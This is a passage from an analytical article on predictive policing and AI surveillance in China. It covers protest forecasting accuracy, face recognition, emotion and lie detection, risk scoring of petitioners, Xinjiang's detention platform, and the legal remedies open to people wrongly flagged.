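The headlines made the forecast probabilities more accurate. One day ahead, the combined system had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.247 for the seasonal model alone. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a roadblock and 0 for none, so lower is better. But roadblocks occurred on about 40 percent of days, and forecasting 40 percent every day would score 0.24, which is slightly better than the seasonal model and only slightly worse than the combined system.

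At one alarm threshold, the system flagged 78 percent of roadblock days, and 51 percent of its alarms were correct. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the results, so these figures slightly overstate the system's performance. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 20 percent of roadblock days, and 66 percent of its alarms were correct. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged about half of the quiet days at the first threshold and 7 percent at the second.

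If a system had the same error rates in a Chinese county with one protest every 300 days, its precision would be about 0.5 percent at the first threshold and 1 percent at the second. Chinese police have much better information than newspaper headlines, so they might forecast considerably better. But the police would have to reduce false alarms greatly before a daily forecast for each county was worth acting on.

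Forecasts are more successful once unrest has started. A road that is blocked today may well be blocked tomorrow, which explains why the simple model did well in Bolivia. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) reports that two machine-learning models forecast the next day's protest activity well during the uprising. The best predictor was recent, visible state brutality.

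The start of a protest is harder to forecast than its continuation. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025) make this point about crises in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, and add that crises are rare and that researchers lack frequent data on fast political changes. Peaceful movements seem to be especially hard to anticipate, since the models in *When the Levee Breaks* (2022) forecast armed conflict significantly better than unarmed conflict. More detailed data may not help much. In *Predicting Protest Escalation by Exploiting Short-Term Dynamics*, Scholz (2025) used 22,479 images to add short-term indicators to forecasts for 13 periods of protest, and the improvements appeared marginal.

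As with burglaries, a language model's general knowledge can't replace local information. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested GPT-4 on forecasting armed conflict a month ahead from its general knowledge and found low precision and recall. GPT-4 is now old, and current models would probably do better, especially if given recent reports.

Some protests in China follow a seasonal pattern. Those over unpaid wages have increased before every Lunar New Year since 2023, according to Freedom House, and in the four months before the 2026 holiday they were 60 percent more common than a year earlier. City officials who know in December which firms are behind on wages therefore have a reasonable list of places where workers may protest, which they could also use to get the workers paid.

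Other protests have almost no precedent. Freedom House has counted at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to one or a few victims brought hundreds of people onto the streets. In June 2026, people in Chongqing protested for four days over a man who had adopted cats and dogs and killed them. It was the first large protest over animal abuse in the data, so a model trained on earlier protests would have had no basis for flagging the news as dangerous.

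### Face recognition and later protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that police technology can reduce unrest in China, whether or not the technology can predict it. The researchers combined 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts, and identified 28,023 of the contracts as public-security contracts with face-recognition companies. Places that had unrest bought more face recognition, and most of the increase came in the following quarter.

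This makes the effect of the purchases hard to measure. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but can't be controlled by police. They checked whether weather that usually favors unrest had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more of the technology.

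Suppose that good weather normally raises the number of incidents in a city from two to three per quarter, but only from two to 2.4 in similar cities with a lot of face recognition. The technology, or something that came with it, would then have prevented 0.6 incidents. The study found a difference in this direction. It found no such difference for face recognition bought by public bodies outside the security system, such as banks and schools, which makes it less likely that the difference arose simply because cities with more of the technology were richer or more modern.

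The result is convincing within its limits, but it doesn't show how face recognition reduced unrest. Police could have identified participants afterwards, or people could have stayed at home because they feared being recognized, and neither would require a forecast. Police in places with unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras, so the cameras and face recognition may have reduced unrest together. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The data also end in 2020, before police began to add language models.

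Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent kept rising while digital surveillance expanded. They add that surveillance may still suppress some dissent, and that it has made anonymous organizing much harder. Protests can increase even if surveillance prevents some of them, because unpaid wages and unfinished flats could have led to even more protests with fewer cameras. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

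### Why protests take governments by surprise

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that some revolutions surprise everyone because people who dislike their government hide their views while the opposition looks weak. A small event can then make the opposition seem stronger, which encourages more people to show what they think, and this makes the opposition seem stronger still. Afterwards, the revolution looks inevitable because everyone can see the anger that people had hidden.

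A small example shows why protests are hard to forecast. Ten workers are angry at their employer. The first is willing to protest alone, the second will join if one person is already there, the third if two are, and so on. All ten end up protesting. If only the second worker were different, and waited for two others instead of one, the first would protest alone and go home. Police who interviewed both groups would find almost no difference between them, even if everyone answered honestly.

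People under heavy surveillance have good reason not to say what they think. More monitoring may therefore give the police more data but make it less informative about what people want, which is a serious problem for any system that measures sentiment on social media.

Kuran's argument applies best to protests against the government. Most of the protests Freedom House counts are about money or housing, and people often complain openly for months before they protest. Police can forecast some of these protests fairly well. Protests against the Party's leadership are rarer and worry officials more, and people would be most careful to hide them.

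Weber similarly argues that human unpredictability will remain the Party's weak point in China, however much AI it uses. His main example is the protests of November 2022 against the government's Covid restrictions. They followed a fire that killed ten people in Ürümqi, in the far west of China, but the largest took place in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometers away. It would have been hard to connect the two using a forecast based on local grievances and incidents.

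The connection was partly visible, though. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that social media spread protests from city to city and from one cause to another between 2009 and 2017, despite censorship. Software that tracked where people were sharing news of the fire might have given Shanghai's police perhaps a day's warning.

Weber's other example is less convincing. In the fall of 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling 65 kilometers from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night, mostly for fun. The rides' popularity shocked the authorities, who shut them down in early November. By then the rides had been going on for weeks in full view of cameras and drones, but officials had failed to judge how many more cyclists would come or how soon to intervene. Better software might have helped them estimate the turnout, since the number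 of riders had been growing.

### Do police need a forecast?

Police may not need to know when a protest will happen if they can stop people from gathering. Weber writes that preventing large crowds is the main goal of Chinese security officials. They can visit a likely organizer, close a metro station or hold up a bus. The chain reaction that makes protests hard to predict can also make them easy to stop early. In the example of the ten workers, if the police keep the first worker at home, none of the others will go.

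This is a good reply to Kuran and Weber, and it also explains why police might accept a very imprecise system. If a warning leads to a five-minute phone call, a false alarm wastes little police time, though it may do more harm to the person who gets the call.

The tactic works only if there is a first worker to find. Homeowners in the same building may already have a chat group, so if the police call one of them, another can still suggest a meeting. Police intervention can also draw more people into a protest. In Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, hundreds of residents protested in August 2025 over how officials had handled the violent bullying of a girl. Police cracked down, and thousands were on the streets that evening. Freedom House reports that detentions in Chongqing also drew more people to the protest over animal abuse after its first day. The finding from Bangladesh about visible brutality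 is consistent with these cases. A discreet phone call is less likely to backfire than an arrest in front of a crowd, but the police have to make it before a crowd forms.

### Protests that did not happen

If the police act on a warning and no protest follows, nobody can tell whether they prevented one or the warning was wrong. Two systems of very different quality could produce exactly the same record:

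| | Good system | Poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 100 |
| Protests that would have happened without police action | 40 | 10 |
| Protests the police stopped | 30 | 0 |
| Protests that took place | 10 | 10 |

A good system with a real precision of 40 percent and a poor one with a real precision of 10 percent can leave the same police record of 100 warnings and 10 protests. A police chief can claim from this record that officers prevented 90 protests, and a critic can reply that 90 warnings were false. With the good system, officers prevented 30 protests and 60 warnings were false, but the record alone doesn't show that.

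Successful prevention also distorts the training data, as it can with burglary patrols. If officers stop most of the rallies that people call for online, a model will learn that such calls rarely lead to rallies, unless its data include what the police did.

A police force could measure the software's accuracy by running it for a few months without showing officers its warnings, then comparing its forecasts with the protests that took place. After that, it could keep withholding a random share of the warnings about small, peaceful disputes. Officials who answer for every mass incident in their district would probably dislike this, because some of the withheld warnings would be right. They may also prefer a record that lets them count every day without a protest as a success.

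## Can the systems tell what a person intends to do?

There is no good evidence that they can. Protesters have to tell each other where to meet, but someone planning an attack alone may tell nobody, so the police have to infer the plan from something else. Chinese companies sell cameras that are supposed to infer a person's state of mind from the body. Universities and police contractors have designed systems that infer it from the person's record, including jobs, phone calls and family quarrels. Some of the measurements are probably accurate and many of the records are true, but neither is nearly enough to show what a person intends to do.

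### Cameras that measure the body

At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, the surveillance company Tiandy showed a camera that measures heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow. It can measure up to six people at a time, and they have to stand in front of it for about ten seconds. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Tiandy claims an accuracy of more than 90 percent.

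A camera can measure a pulse because blood absorbs light. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the face, which makes the skin very slightly darker. Software can average the color of a patch of cheek in every frame, remove the effects of movement and lighting, and look for a regular rhythm. Over ten seconds, miscounting by one beat changes the result by 6 beats a minute. Blood pressure is harder to measure because skin color doesn't show it directly. The software has to estimate it from the shape of the pulse, after training on people who also wore a blood pressure cuff.

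Tiandy's 90 percent figure could mean that nine readings in ten are close enough, or that a typical reading is off by less than 10 percent. Tiandy recommends the camera for waiting areas outside interrogation rooms, where four cameras could cover two dozen people. If one reading in ten were wrong, about 10 of the 96 values on the screen for those people would be wrong.

That may still be good enough for some of the uses Tiandy proposes, such as warning that a detainee is having a medical crisis. The company also says the system can flag officers who leave a detainee unattended or conduct an interrogation alone. These functions could protect detainees, and they don't require knowing what a detainee is thinking.

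Companies at the fair also made the much stronger claim that their equipment could help assess a suspect's mental state and risk level, and the article's summary even mentions "core motivation". Even an accurate pulse reading can't reveal a motive. A man with a heart rate of 110 outside an interrogation room may be guilty, innocent and terrified, or feverish, while someone who feels justified in what he is about to do may have a pulse of 65.

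### Faces and lies

Software that recognizes emotions usually relies on the idea that each emotion has its own facial expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence and found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions varied widely between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression could accompany several emotions.

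*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined the results of many studies. The full expression predicted for an emotion appeared in about 13 percent of cases, and at least part of it appeared in about 23 percent.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in a government office are angry. If 23 percent of the angry people scowl, and so do 10 percent of the others, who may be concentrating or short-sighted, a perfect scowl detector picks out about 15 people, nine of them angry. It misses the other 31 angry people. A sharper camera wouldn't help, because the detector already catches every scowl, but adding voice and posture might help. Even a perfect anger detector wouldn't show what people intend to do, and most angry people in a government office complain and go home.

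Companies are also trying to detect lies. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) reports that AI lie detection was among the technology at another police fair, in Lianyungang in September 2026. The traditional lie detector, the polygraph, records pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) concluded that, when the questions concern a specific incident, the test tells lies from truth with accuracy well above chance but well below perfect. Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same reactions as lying.

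AI may improve on the polygraph by combining more signals, but a lie detector can still only test statements, such as a suspect's claim that he wasn't in the shop on Tuesday. Police can't question everyone who walks past a camera, so lie detection could help only after they had picked someone out for another reason.

Tay also describes a robot dog that its maker, Nexwise, has trained to respond to more than 200 scenarios, including suspicious or hostile behavior. It fires a net at a person who raises a knife. This is detecting a visible threat rather than predicting one, though it could well save a life. Nexwise has sold such devices to 30 cities. The places using the dog include Zhuhai, where Fan Weiqiu's weapon was a car rather than a knife.

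### A score for petitioners

The Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing has designed a system that uses both the body and the record. It is meant for petitioners. According to the China Media Project, noise sensors and cameras in places where citizens meet officials would look for heightened emotion and send the police a warning. The system also takes "Life Observations" into account. It rates people as high risk if they

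- have spread inflammatory comments on social media more than three times in a month,
- have had no steady work for over a year, or have no social security,
- are homeless, or
- have reportedly not left home for seven days or more.

A hypothetical petitioner hurt his back in a furniture factory and wants the county to make his employer pay. He hasn't had steady work for 14 months because he can't lift anything. During one bad spell he spends eight days in bed, and that month he writes four furious posts about the official who lost his file. He now meets three of the conditions without having thought of harming anyone. All three come from the same injury, though they look like separate warnings.

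One condition seems to be enough for a high rating. If each of the four applied to 10 percent of petitioners, independently of the others, the share of petitioners who met at least one would be

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

The share would be somewhat lower in practice because misfortunes overlap, but adding conditions to such a list can only increase the number of people flagged. If the university instead required all four conditions, almost nobody would qualify, and those who did would be the most unfortunate petitioners, not necessarily the most dangerous. A healthy man with a job and a plan to attack an official would not be flagged.

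Someone also has to decide which comments are inflammatory. For the Australian Strategic Policy Institute study *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors in China and found that automated censorship still depends on people for cultural and political judgment. They also judged that DeepSeek and most other commercial models can't yet analyze opinion effectively in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, though the government is paying for models that can. Until those models are available, a petitioner who writes in one of these languages is more likely to be rated wrongly.

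Some of the information could be useful if officials interpreted it differently. A neighbor who hasn't left home for a week may need a doctor, and a grid worker can quickly find out by knocking on the door. The China Media Project reports that petitioners often become desperate after years in a system that rarely resolves complaints. Finding the injured man's file might therefore reduce the risk more than giving him a risk score would.

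### A language model as the judge

In an August 2025 patent, Guizhou Normal University proposed a system for predicting "social governance incidents" that would use one of OpenAI's GPT models as its "core reasoning tool". The system would use reports on a person's "personality traits", "long-term emotional states" and "degree of exposure to negative cultural influences". Its risk factors include a criminal record, drug abuse, serious mental illness and tense family relationships. According to the China Media Project, the patent doesn't specify how anyone would collect the data on cultural influences.

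OpenAI has barred individual users in China since 2024, but businesses there can still use its models through Microsoft's cloud service. A Chinese model could do the same job. Access to a particular model matters less than what any language model would contribute.

A program could combine the reports into a single text and ask the model for a risk rating with reasons. A hypothetical woman with schizophrenia takes her medication, is often sad and doesn't speak to her brother. Her file would list a serious mental illness, a poor emotional state and a family conflict. The model was trained on a great deal of writing that links these traits to violence, partly because newspapers report the rare patient who attacks a stranger and ignore the many who don't. It might rate her as high risk and give three plausible reasons, but it could probably write an equally good explanation for a low rating.

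The best argument for the proposal is that a language model can use details that a fixed rule leaves out. A rule treats a 20-year-old conviction for stealing a bicycle and a recent one for stabbing as the same "criminal record", while a model can distinguish them. If someone has recorded the details, it can also distinguish a woman who quarrels with everyone from one who avoids her husband because he broke her arm. Such a system would probably make fewer absurd mistakes than the Chongqing rules.

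That would make the model better at interpreting files, but the university would still have to test its predictions. It could give the model old files that end on a certain date and compare the ratings with what those people did over the next two years. It could also submit each file twice, with and without the diagnosis, to see how much the diagnosis changes the rating. Without such tests, an officer could judge a prediction only by the model's explanation, and a persuasive explanation can make a bad prediction harder to reject.

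### What happened in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in northwest China, have already acted on this kind of judgment. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and sent officers the names of people to investigate. Officials then sent many of those people to "political education" camps. The camps held up to one million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, according to credible estimates.

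Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* examines a 2017 version of the app that connected officers to the platform, which a Berlin security company reverse-engineered. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of people for special attention. It alerted officers when somebody used more electricity than normal, and avoiding the front door counted as suspicious. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as requiring an officer to investigate if a car's driver wasn't its registered owner.

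James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents, described the platform to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgment. This sounds very different from a list of simple rules. The central software, which Human Rights Watch couldn't examine, may have been more advanced than the app, but even simple rules replace human judgment if officers are afraid to question them.

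Many of the systems apparently didn't identify what a person intended to do. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) drew on internal documents, a leaked copy of the software and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers. According to the report, administrators often rated people on a 100-point scale and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. A local official's screen showed tags such as "unemployed" and "goes out at night", next to a button that produced a list of people to detain.

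The system also made technical errors. Emails from the supplier, Landasoft, show engineers rushing to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people wrongly rated as high-risk could go free. A former officer who checked identity cards found that the cameras often misidentified people. Yet Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, said superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie" and that the platform's targets were "absolutely correct".

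According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform produced 24,412 names during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of these people (64 percent) to camps and formally arrested 706 (3 percent). ICIJ reports that some of the others were missing or dead, and that students and government officials were "difficult to handle". These explanations do not include an officer investigating someone and finding them harmless. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication", but Mulvenon found that they matched the format of genuine classified papers.

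Human Rights Watch (2020) analyzed another leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for about one detention in ten, and records no accusation that anyone in that group committed or planned violence. About four in five people in that group were detained because of a relative. The platform flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called it.

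Officials also had quotas. One official told Human Rights Watch that after a while they arrested people at random, including drunkards and lazy people, and accused them of extremism. He and his colleagues had too many alerts to check, so when the platform lost track of a villager, they would suggest to the villager that he had been working in his fields and enter that as his answer. If engineers later trained a model on these records, it would learn whom officials had detained to fill a quota and which excuses they had accepted.

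Chinese officials reply that the policy worked, because Xinjiang had no terrorist attacks in the three years before 2019. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the platform could identify attackers. A government that locks up as many as one in 13 members of a population may well lock up some people who would have become violent, even if it chooses them at random.

Xinjiang was an extreme case, and officials there wanted mass detention anyway. Police elsewhere would probably use similar scores more sparingly. But by early 2020 the platform's builder had also supplied a system of the same name to the city of Yinchuan for about Rmb281 million. Human Rights Watch couldn't establish how Yinchuan uses it.

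### Detailed profiles

Newer systems could use much richer data than a list of tags. In 2025, a large set of internal documents leaked from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes minutes and progress reports from the leak on using language models to combine people's location histories, browsing and social ties. Geedge's researchers wanted to profile "harmful" individuals and anticipate what they might do next, and with whom.

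In 2024, the last year the leak covers, the researchers complained of a shortage of advanced chips. They turned to static stores of knowledge, including knowledge graphs like the one Pudong's police want. Benson and Goldstein call the system's current abilities unclear and suspect that its predictions may be weaker than its designers hope. Their doubts are more credible because they argue for tighter American controls on chip exports, which gives them a reason to emphasize the danger.

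Some of the predictions could be very accurate. If a woman has gone to the same unregistered church every Sunday for a year, software can predict where she will be next Sunday and who will be with her. That may be all the police need to detain the whole congregation. But the prediction works because she follows a routine. A first protest or an attack is a departure from routine, so the police can learn very little about it from a year of someone's ordinary habits.

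A researcher found a police database exposed online that a contractor had developed for the police in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, to track foreigners. It appeared to be a demonstration version, but HRIC reports that it held real people's data, including identity photographs of foreign journalists who were in Beijing around 2021. The entry for Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for the Telegraph, labeled her "trackable" and contained her passport number, a chart of her contacts and 78 sightings of her at a single intersection. An officer could use this information to find her or guess whom she was meeting. The officer might also infer from the sightings that she lived nearby, but couldn't tell from them what she was going to write.

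Procurement records suggest that police are mostly buying the ability to identify and follow people. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), a C4ADS study of four regions, concludes that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and are acquiring biometric tools that use AI. Tatlow and Feng put the number of records at 346,298, nearly half of them from Inner Mongolia.

Introvigne (2026) reports in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that the researchers searched documents for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged those that contained at least two. In Xinjiang, this produced 368 contracts. Only 55 named a police bureau as the buyer, so looking at police purchases alone would miss the other 313. The researchers add that the most sensitive contracts may never appear online.

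The official phrases that Tatlow and Feng quote from the search terms include "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons". A face-recognition camera can find the people whom officials put in these categories, but it can't determine whether they belong there.

### Why a pattern is not an intention

A risk score compares a person with people in past cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 in every 1,000 people with a certain record later attack someone, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the general population. The correlation would be very strong, with the group's risk 200 times as high. A score of 0.2 percent would be exactly right for the group, but all 1,000 people would get that score, including the 998 who never attack anyone.

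The obvious remedy is to use more detail, so that the police compare each person with fewer and more similar people. For common events such as late loan payments, this works well. For attacks, the past cases run out. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person, such as whether he is divorced or in debt, can combine in

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

ways. The larger of the two counts that Thornton cites has 171 "revenge against society" attacks in ten years. Even if every attacker had a different combination, more than 99.9 percent of the combinations would contain no attacker at all. A model fills the gaps by assuming that people with similar records carry similar risks. That is a reasonable assumption for lenders, who can check it against millions of loans, but the police have almost nothing to check it against.

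Intentions also change. When Fan turned around at the sports center on the evening before his attack, he may not have known whether he would go through with it. Even a camera that could read his mind might have shown only that he was undecided.

People infer each other's intentions every day, often correctly. If a man buys petrol, asks when his neighbor gets home and tells a friend that he will burn down her door, the police should take him seriously. These acts are good evidence of what he intends because, unlike unemployment or a bad back, they are steps towards the same goal, and he has said what that goal is.

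Language models could help most here. A model that reads messages could pick out the man's threat from millions of ordinary messages. An officer would still have to find out whether he meant it, since people say such things in anger or as a joke. The police would also need access to a great many private messages, nearly all of them harmless. And the model would miss a plan that someone never put into words.

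### Attackers with no record

People who keep quiet and have no police record are the hardest to predict, and the attacks of November 2024 made them the most urgent cases for the government. A system that learns from known offenders has little to compare them with. The Chongqing rules would hardly have singled Fan out. They look for people who have had no steady work for more than a year, which may have been true of Fan as a pensioner but is also true of nearly every other pensioner. They also cover petitioners, but Fan isn't known to have been one.

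His new SUV and its heavy bumper might have been a better clue. Software could link them to his dispute over a divorce settlement if the police had records of all three. But people often buy a car after a divorce, and some choose heavy bumpers. The combination looks sinister now because everyone knows what he did with the car. The software could have learned it as a warning sign only from earlier attackers who had prepared in the same way, and the pattern may not help identify a future attacker who uses a different weapon, such as a knife.

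The police can also protect people without knowing who is dangerous. A solid barrier, like those that went up around schools during Operation Winter, stops a car whether the driver means to hit people or has lost control.

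## What does Chinese law allow, and what can a wrongly flagged person do?

A mistaken warning can lead police to visit an innocent person's home. Chinese law gives that person several rights, even against the police. But most of these rights are useless to someone who doesn't know about the warning, and the police often don't have to disclose it.

### What the police may do

The main statute is the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), which covers both state bodies and companies. Companies usually need people's consent to use their data. The police can use data without consent if they need it for their statutory duties, but they have to stay within their legal powers and use no more data than necessary. They are also supposed to inform the people whose data they use, unless another law requires secrecy or the notice would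 hinder their work.

The National People's Congress allows cameras in public places only where they are necessary for public security, and requires prominent signs. Operators may use the pictures only for that purpose unless the people in them consent. This stops a shopping mall from using its security cameras for marketing, but it hardly restricts the police, because maintaining public security is their job.

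The *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), issued by China's State Council, brought in more detailed rules on cameras in April 2025. The State Council presented them as protecting privacy while safeguarding public security. They ban cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms. Operators must register their systems with the county police and log who retrieved which footage and why. They must store footage for at least 30 days, and then delete whatever has served its purpose. The regulations set no general maximum storage time, so police can keep a recording for as long as they have a use for it.

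State bodies that retrieve footage must follow legal procedures and take only what their duties require. But the regulations have no article on what software may do with the footage. They define a video system as one that collects, transmits, displays and stores images, and don't mention alerts, risk scores or searches by description. If an operator deletes a clip after 30 days, it is unclear whether the police must also delete an embedding made from it or a label such as "loitering". The data protection law probably covers both if they can be linked to an identifiable person, but the police would be the first to judge whether they still needed the data.

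Face recognition has its own rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), in force since June 2025. Users must have a specific purpose and "sufficient necessity", and must assess the risks to people's rights beforehand. Anyone who stores the faces of at least 100,000 people must register with the internet regulator at provincial level or above.

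Several articles of the measures allow exceptions under other laws, though none exempts the police by name. For example, police can skip the notice to individuals if another law allows it. Facial data must normally stay inside the recognition device and off the internet unless another law provides otherwise. This may not affect police cameras much, since many use dedicated lines. The measures don't apply to research or to training algorithms, so a company that trained its software on faces from street cameras would have to follow the data protection law but not the stricter rules on faces.

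The Ministry of Public Security and the internet regulator issued these measures jointly, and Wang Xiaohong, the minister who ordered the move towards predictive policing, signed them. The police also help to enforce them, which makes sense when a hotel scans its guests' faces but is a weak check when a police station does the same.

### Rules on police AI

No rule published in 2026 appears to specifically cover police use of AI. The ministry issued a decree about algorithms that August, but it gives the police power over other organizations. According to ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026), officers have been able to inspect companies' data processing since October, and the checks on international operations cover algorithm safety.

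The most relevant guidance for police chatbots is probably the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the state planning commission for government departments in general. Suggested uses include spotting "anomalous behavior" in video and recommending how to handle law enforcement cases. Models are to play only a "supportive" role. Departments should test them before launch, label their output, warn users of their limits, and guard against invented facts, for instance by having staff check the text.

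Police who followed this advice would avoid many of the errors that can get into automated reports. But the guidelines are presented as a basic reference, don't name the police, and give individuals no new way to complain.

China's May 2026 rules on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may go further. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* lists public safety among the high-risk sectors that will face mandatory standards, registration and product recalls. The rules also leave the final decision to the user. In a police station the user is an officer, so this protects the officer's authority over the software but does little directly for anyone the software flags.

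### One wrong alert

Suppose a man waits for 40 minutes outside a government office in Shanghai while his sister renews a permit inside. A camera flags him for loitering. Two officers check his identity card, ask what he is doing there and let him go. One of them writes, "Loitered near government office, questioned." The stop takes ten minutes, and the note stays in a police database.

The note can do more harm than the questioning. Imagine that a scoring system treats each record of suspicious behavior as making a person five times as likely to cause trouble. With one note, his estimated risk is five times too high. If he waits there again and gets a second note, and the system treats the two as independent evidence, the estimate is

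5 × 5 = 25

times too high. He has done nothing except wait for his sister twice, and the first note may have made officers more likely to stop him the second time.

Police could prevent most of this by recording that he had an innocent explanation and excluding such cases from later scores. The 2025 video regulations don't specifically require this, but the data protection law requires data to be accurate and complete, which gives him an argument if he ever finds out about the note.

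An alert can also lead to much worse than a few questions. In Xinjiang, alerts led to detention, and an unusual amount of fuel in a vehicle could trigger one, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford.

The man in Shanghai has these rights on paper:

| Right | Article of the data protection law | Difficulty in his case |
|---|---|---|
| To see and copy his data | 45 | Doesn't apply where police may withhold notice |
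| To correct wrong or incomplete data | 46 | He has to know what the record contains |
| To have data deleted | 47 | Police can answer that they still need it |
| To get an explanation of an automated decision | 24 | He has to know that software was involved, and the effect on him must be significant |
| To refuse a purely automated decision | 24 | An officer decided to question him |
| To claim damages | 69 | His loss is small |

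Article 46 gives him a right to correction with no exception for the police, but he can't correct a record he isn't allowed to see. Even if he could see the note, he would find nothing false in it, because he did loiter and the officers did question him. The error is the inference that this makes him dangerous, which may exist only as a number in another database. His best argument would be that the note is incomplete because it leaves out his sister.

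Article 24 was written partly with companies in mind, since it also covers prices and advertising, but the law applies it to state bodies too. It lets a person refuse a decision made "only" by software, and this wording is a weakness because an officer who glances at an alert and clicks "approve" may remove that right. The right to an explanation should still apply after the officer approves the alert. It would be valuable if courts enforced it against the police, because the flagged person could then learn that a timer had produced the alert.

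### Where he can complain

The easiest step is to complain to the police or the internet regulator. Anyone may report police misuse of the video system, and the regulations require higher-ranking police or another responsible authority to correct it and discipline those responsible. Under the data protection law, as China Justice Observer reproduces it, the authority that receives a complaint about illegal data use must tell the complainant the result.

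The penalties depend on who broke the law. A company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its annual turnover for a serious violation. A police force faces an order to correct the problem, and its officers face discipline. A fine on a police force would come out of public money, so the difference is less unfair than it seems. Discipline could work better than a fine if superiors used it, but the superiors deciding on the complaint may be the same people who ordered the system and want good results from it.

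He could also ask for administrative review, in which a higher authority reconsiders an official decision, or bring an administrative lawsuit, in which a court rules on whether the decision was lawful. These routes suit somebody who has received a fine or a detention order. They are much harder to use against a risk score, because the police may argue that the score is internal information and that they haven't yet made a decision about him.

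A wrongly flagged person could also sue over the data itself. If the police refuse his request to see or correct it, Article 50 requires them to give reasons and lets him sue. He probably has to make the request first. *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, mentions a Q&A that ruled out direct lawsuits to enforce the right to access or copy personal data.

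If he sues for damages, the law helps him by requiring the organization that used his data to prove it wasn't at fault. But the court would base the damages mainly on his losses, and ten minutes of his time are worth less than a lawyer would charge for a first letter. A joint case for thousands of wrongly flagged people would make more sense. Only prosecutors, certain consumer organizations and a body chosen by the internet regulator can bring such a case, so a human rights group couldn't do so on its own initiative.

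The last of the four routes, petitioning, needs no lawyer but is the riskiest. Petitioners are among the "key persons" whom police watch, and the system designed in Chongqing would score them for angry comments and lack of work. A person who petitions because of a wrongful flag can therefore become someone police are supposed to flag under their own rules. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) warns that the move to predictive policing is a bad sign for the most vulnerable people, and petitioners are among them.

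There seem to be no public figures on how many people have challenged a police alert in any of these ways, or how many succeeded. Some complaints may well work, especially those about an obvious mistake such as a wrong identity number, which an officer can fix without admitting that the system is unreliable. If the government wanted to show that the safeguards work, it could publish the number of complaints, corrections and disciplined officers without revealing anything about a particular investigation.

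### If the case reaches court

Suppose officers stop the man a third time, and he loses his temper, pushes one of them and faces a criminal charge. In Shanghai, his case could then go through the 206 System, software that connects the records of police, prosecutors and courts. In 2017, the Party's central law enforcement commission told Shanghai to develop the system. The company iFlytek built it, and it went into use in 2019.

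Some of its functions could help him. It records how police collected evidence and checks whether the evidence is complete, which might reveal that the officers never asked his sister to confirm his story. But Ryan and colleagues, who describe the system in detail, worry more about another function, which assesses how much "social danger" a suspect poses and advises officials on whether to arrest him or suspend his sentence.

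Two academics with inside access studied data from 2018 to 2021 and found that decisions about arrest, detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables. These included the seriousness of the alleged crime, whether the suspect had admitted guilt, and the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Such facts can be relevant, since someone with a steady job may be less likely to run away. But using them could also keep a poor suspect in jail before trial when a richer one accused of the same offence would be released.

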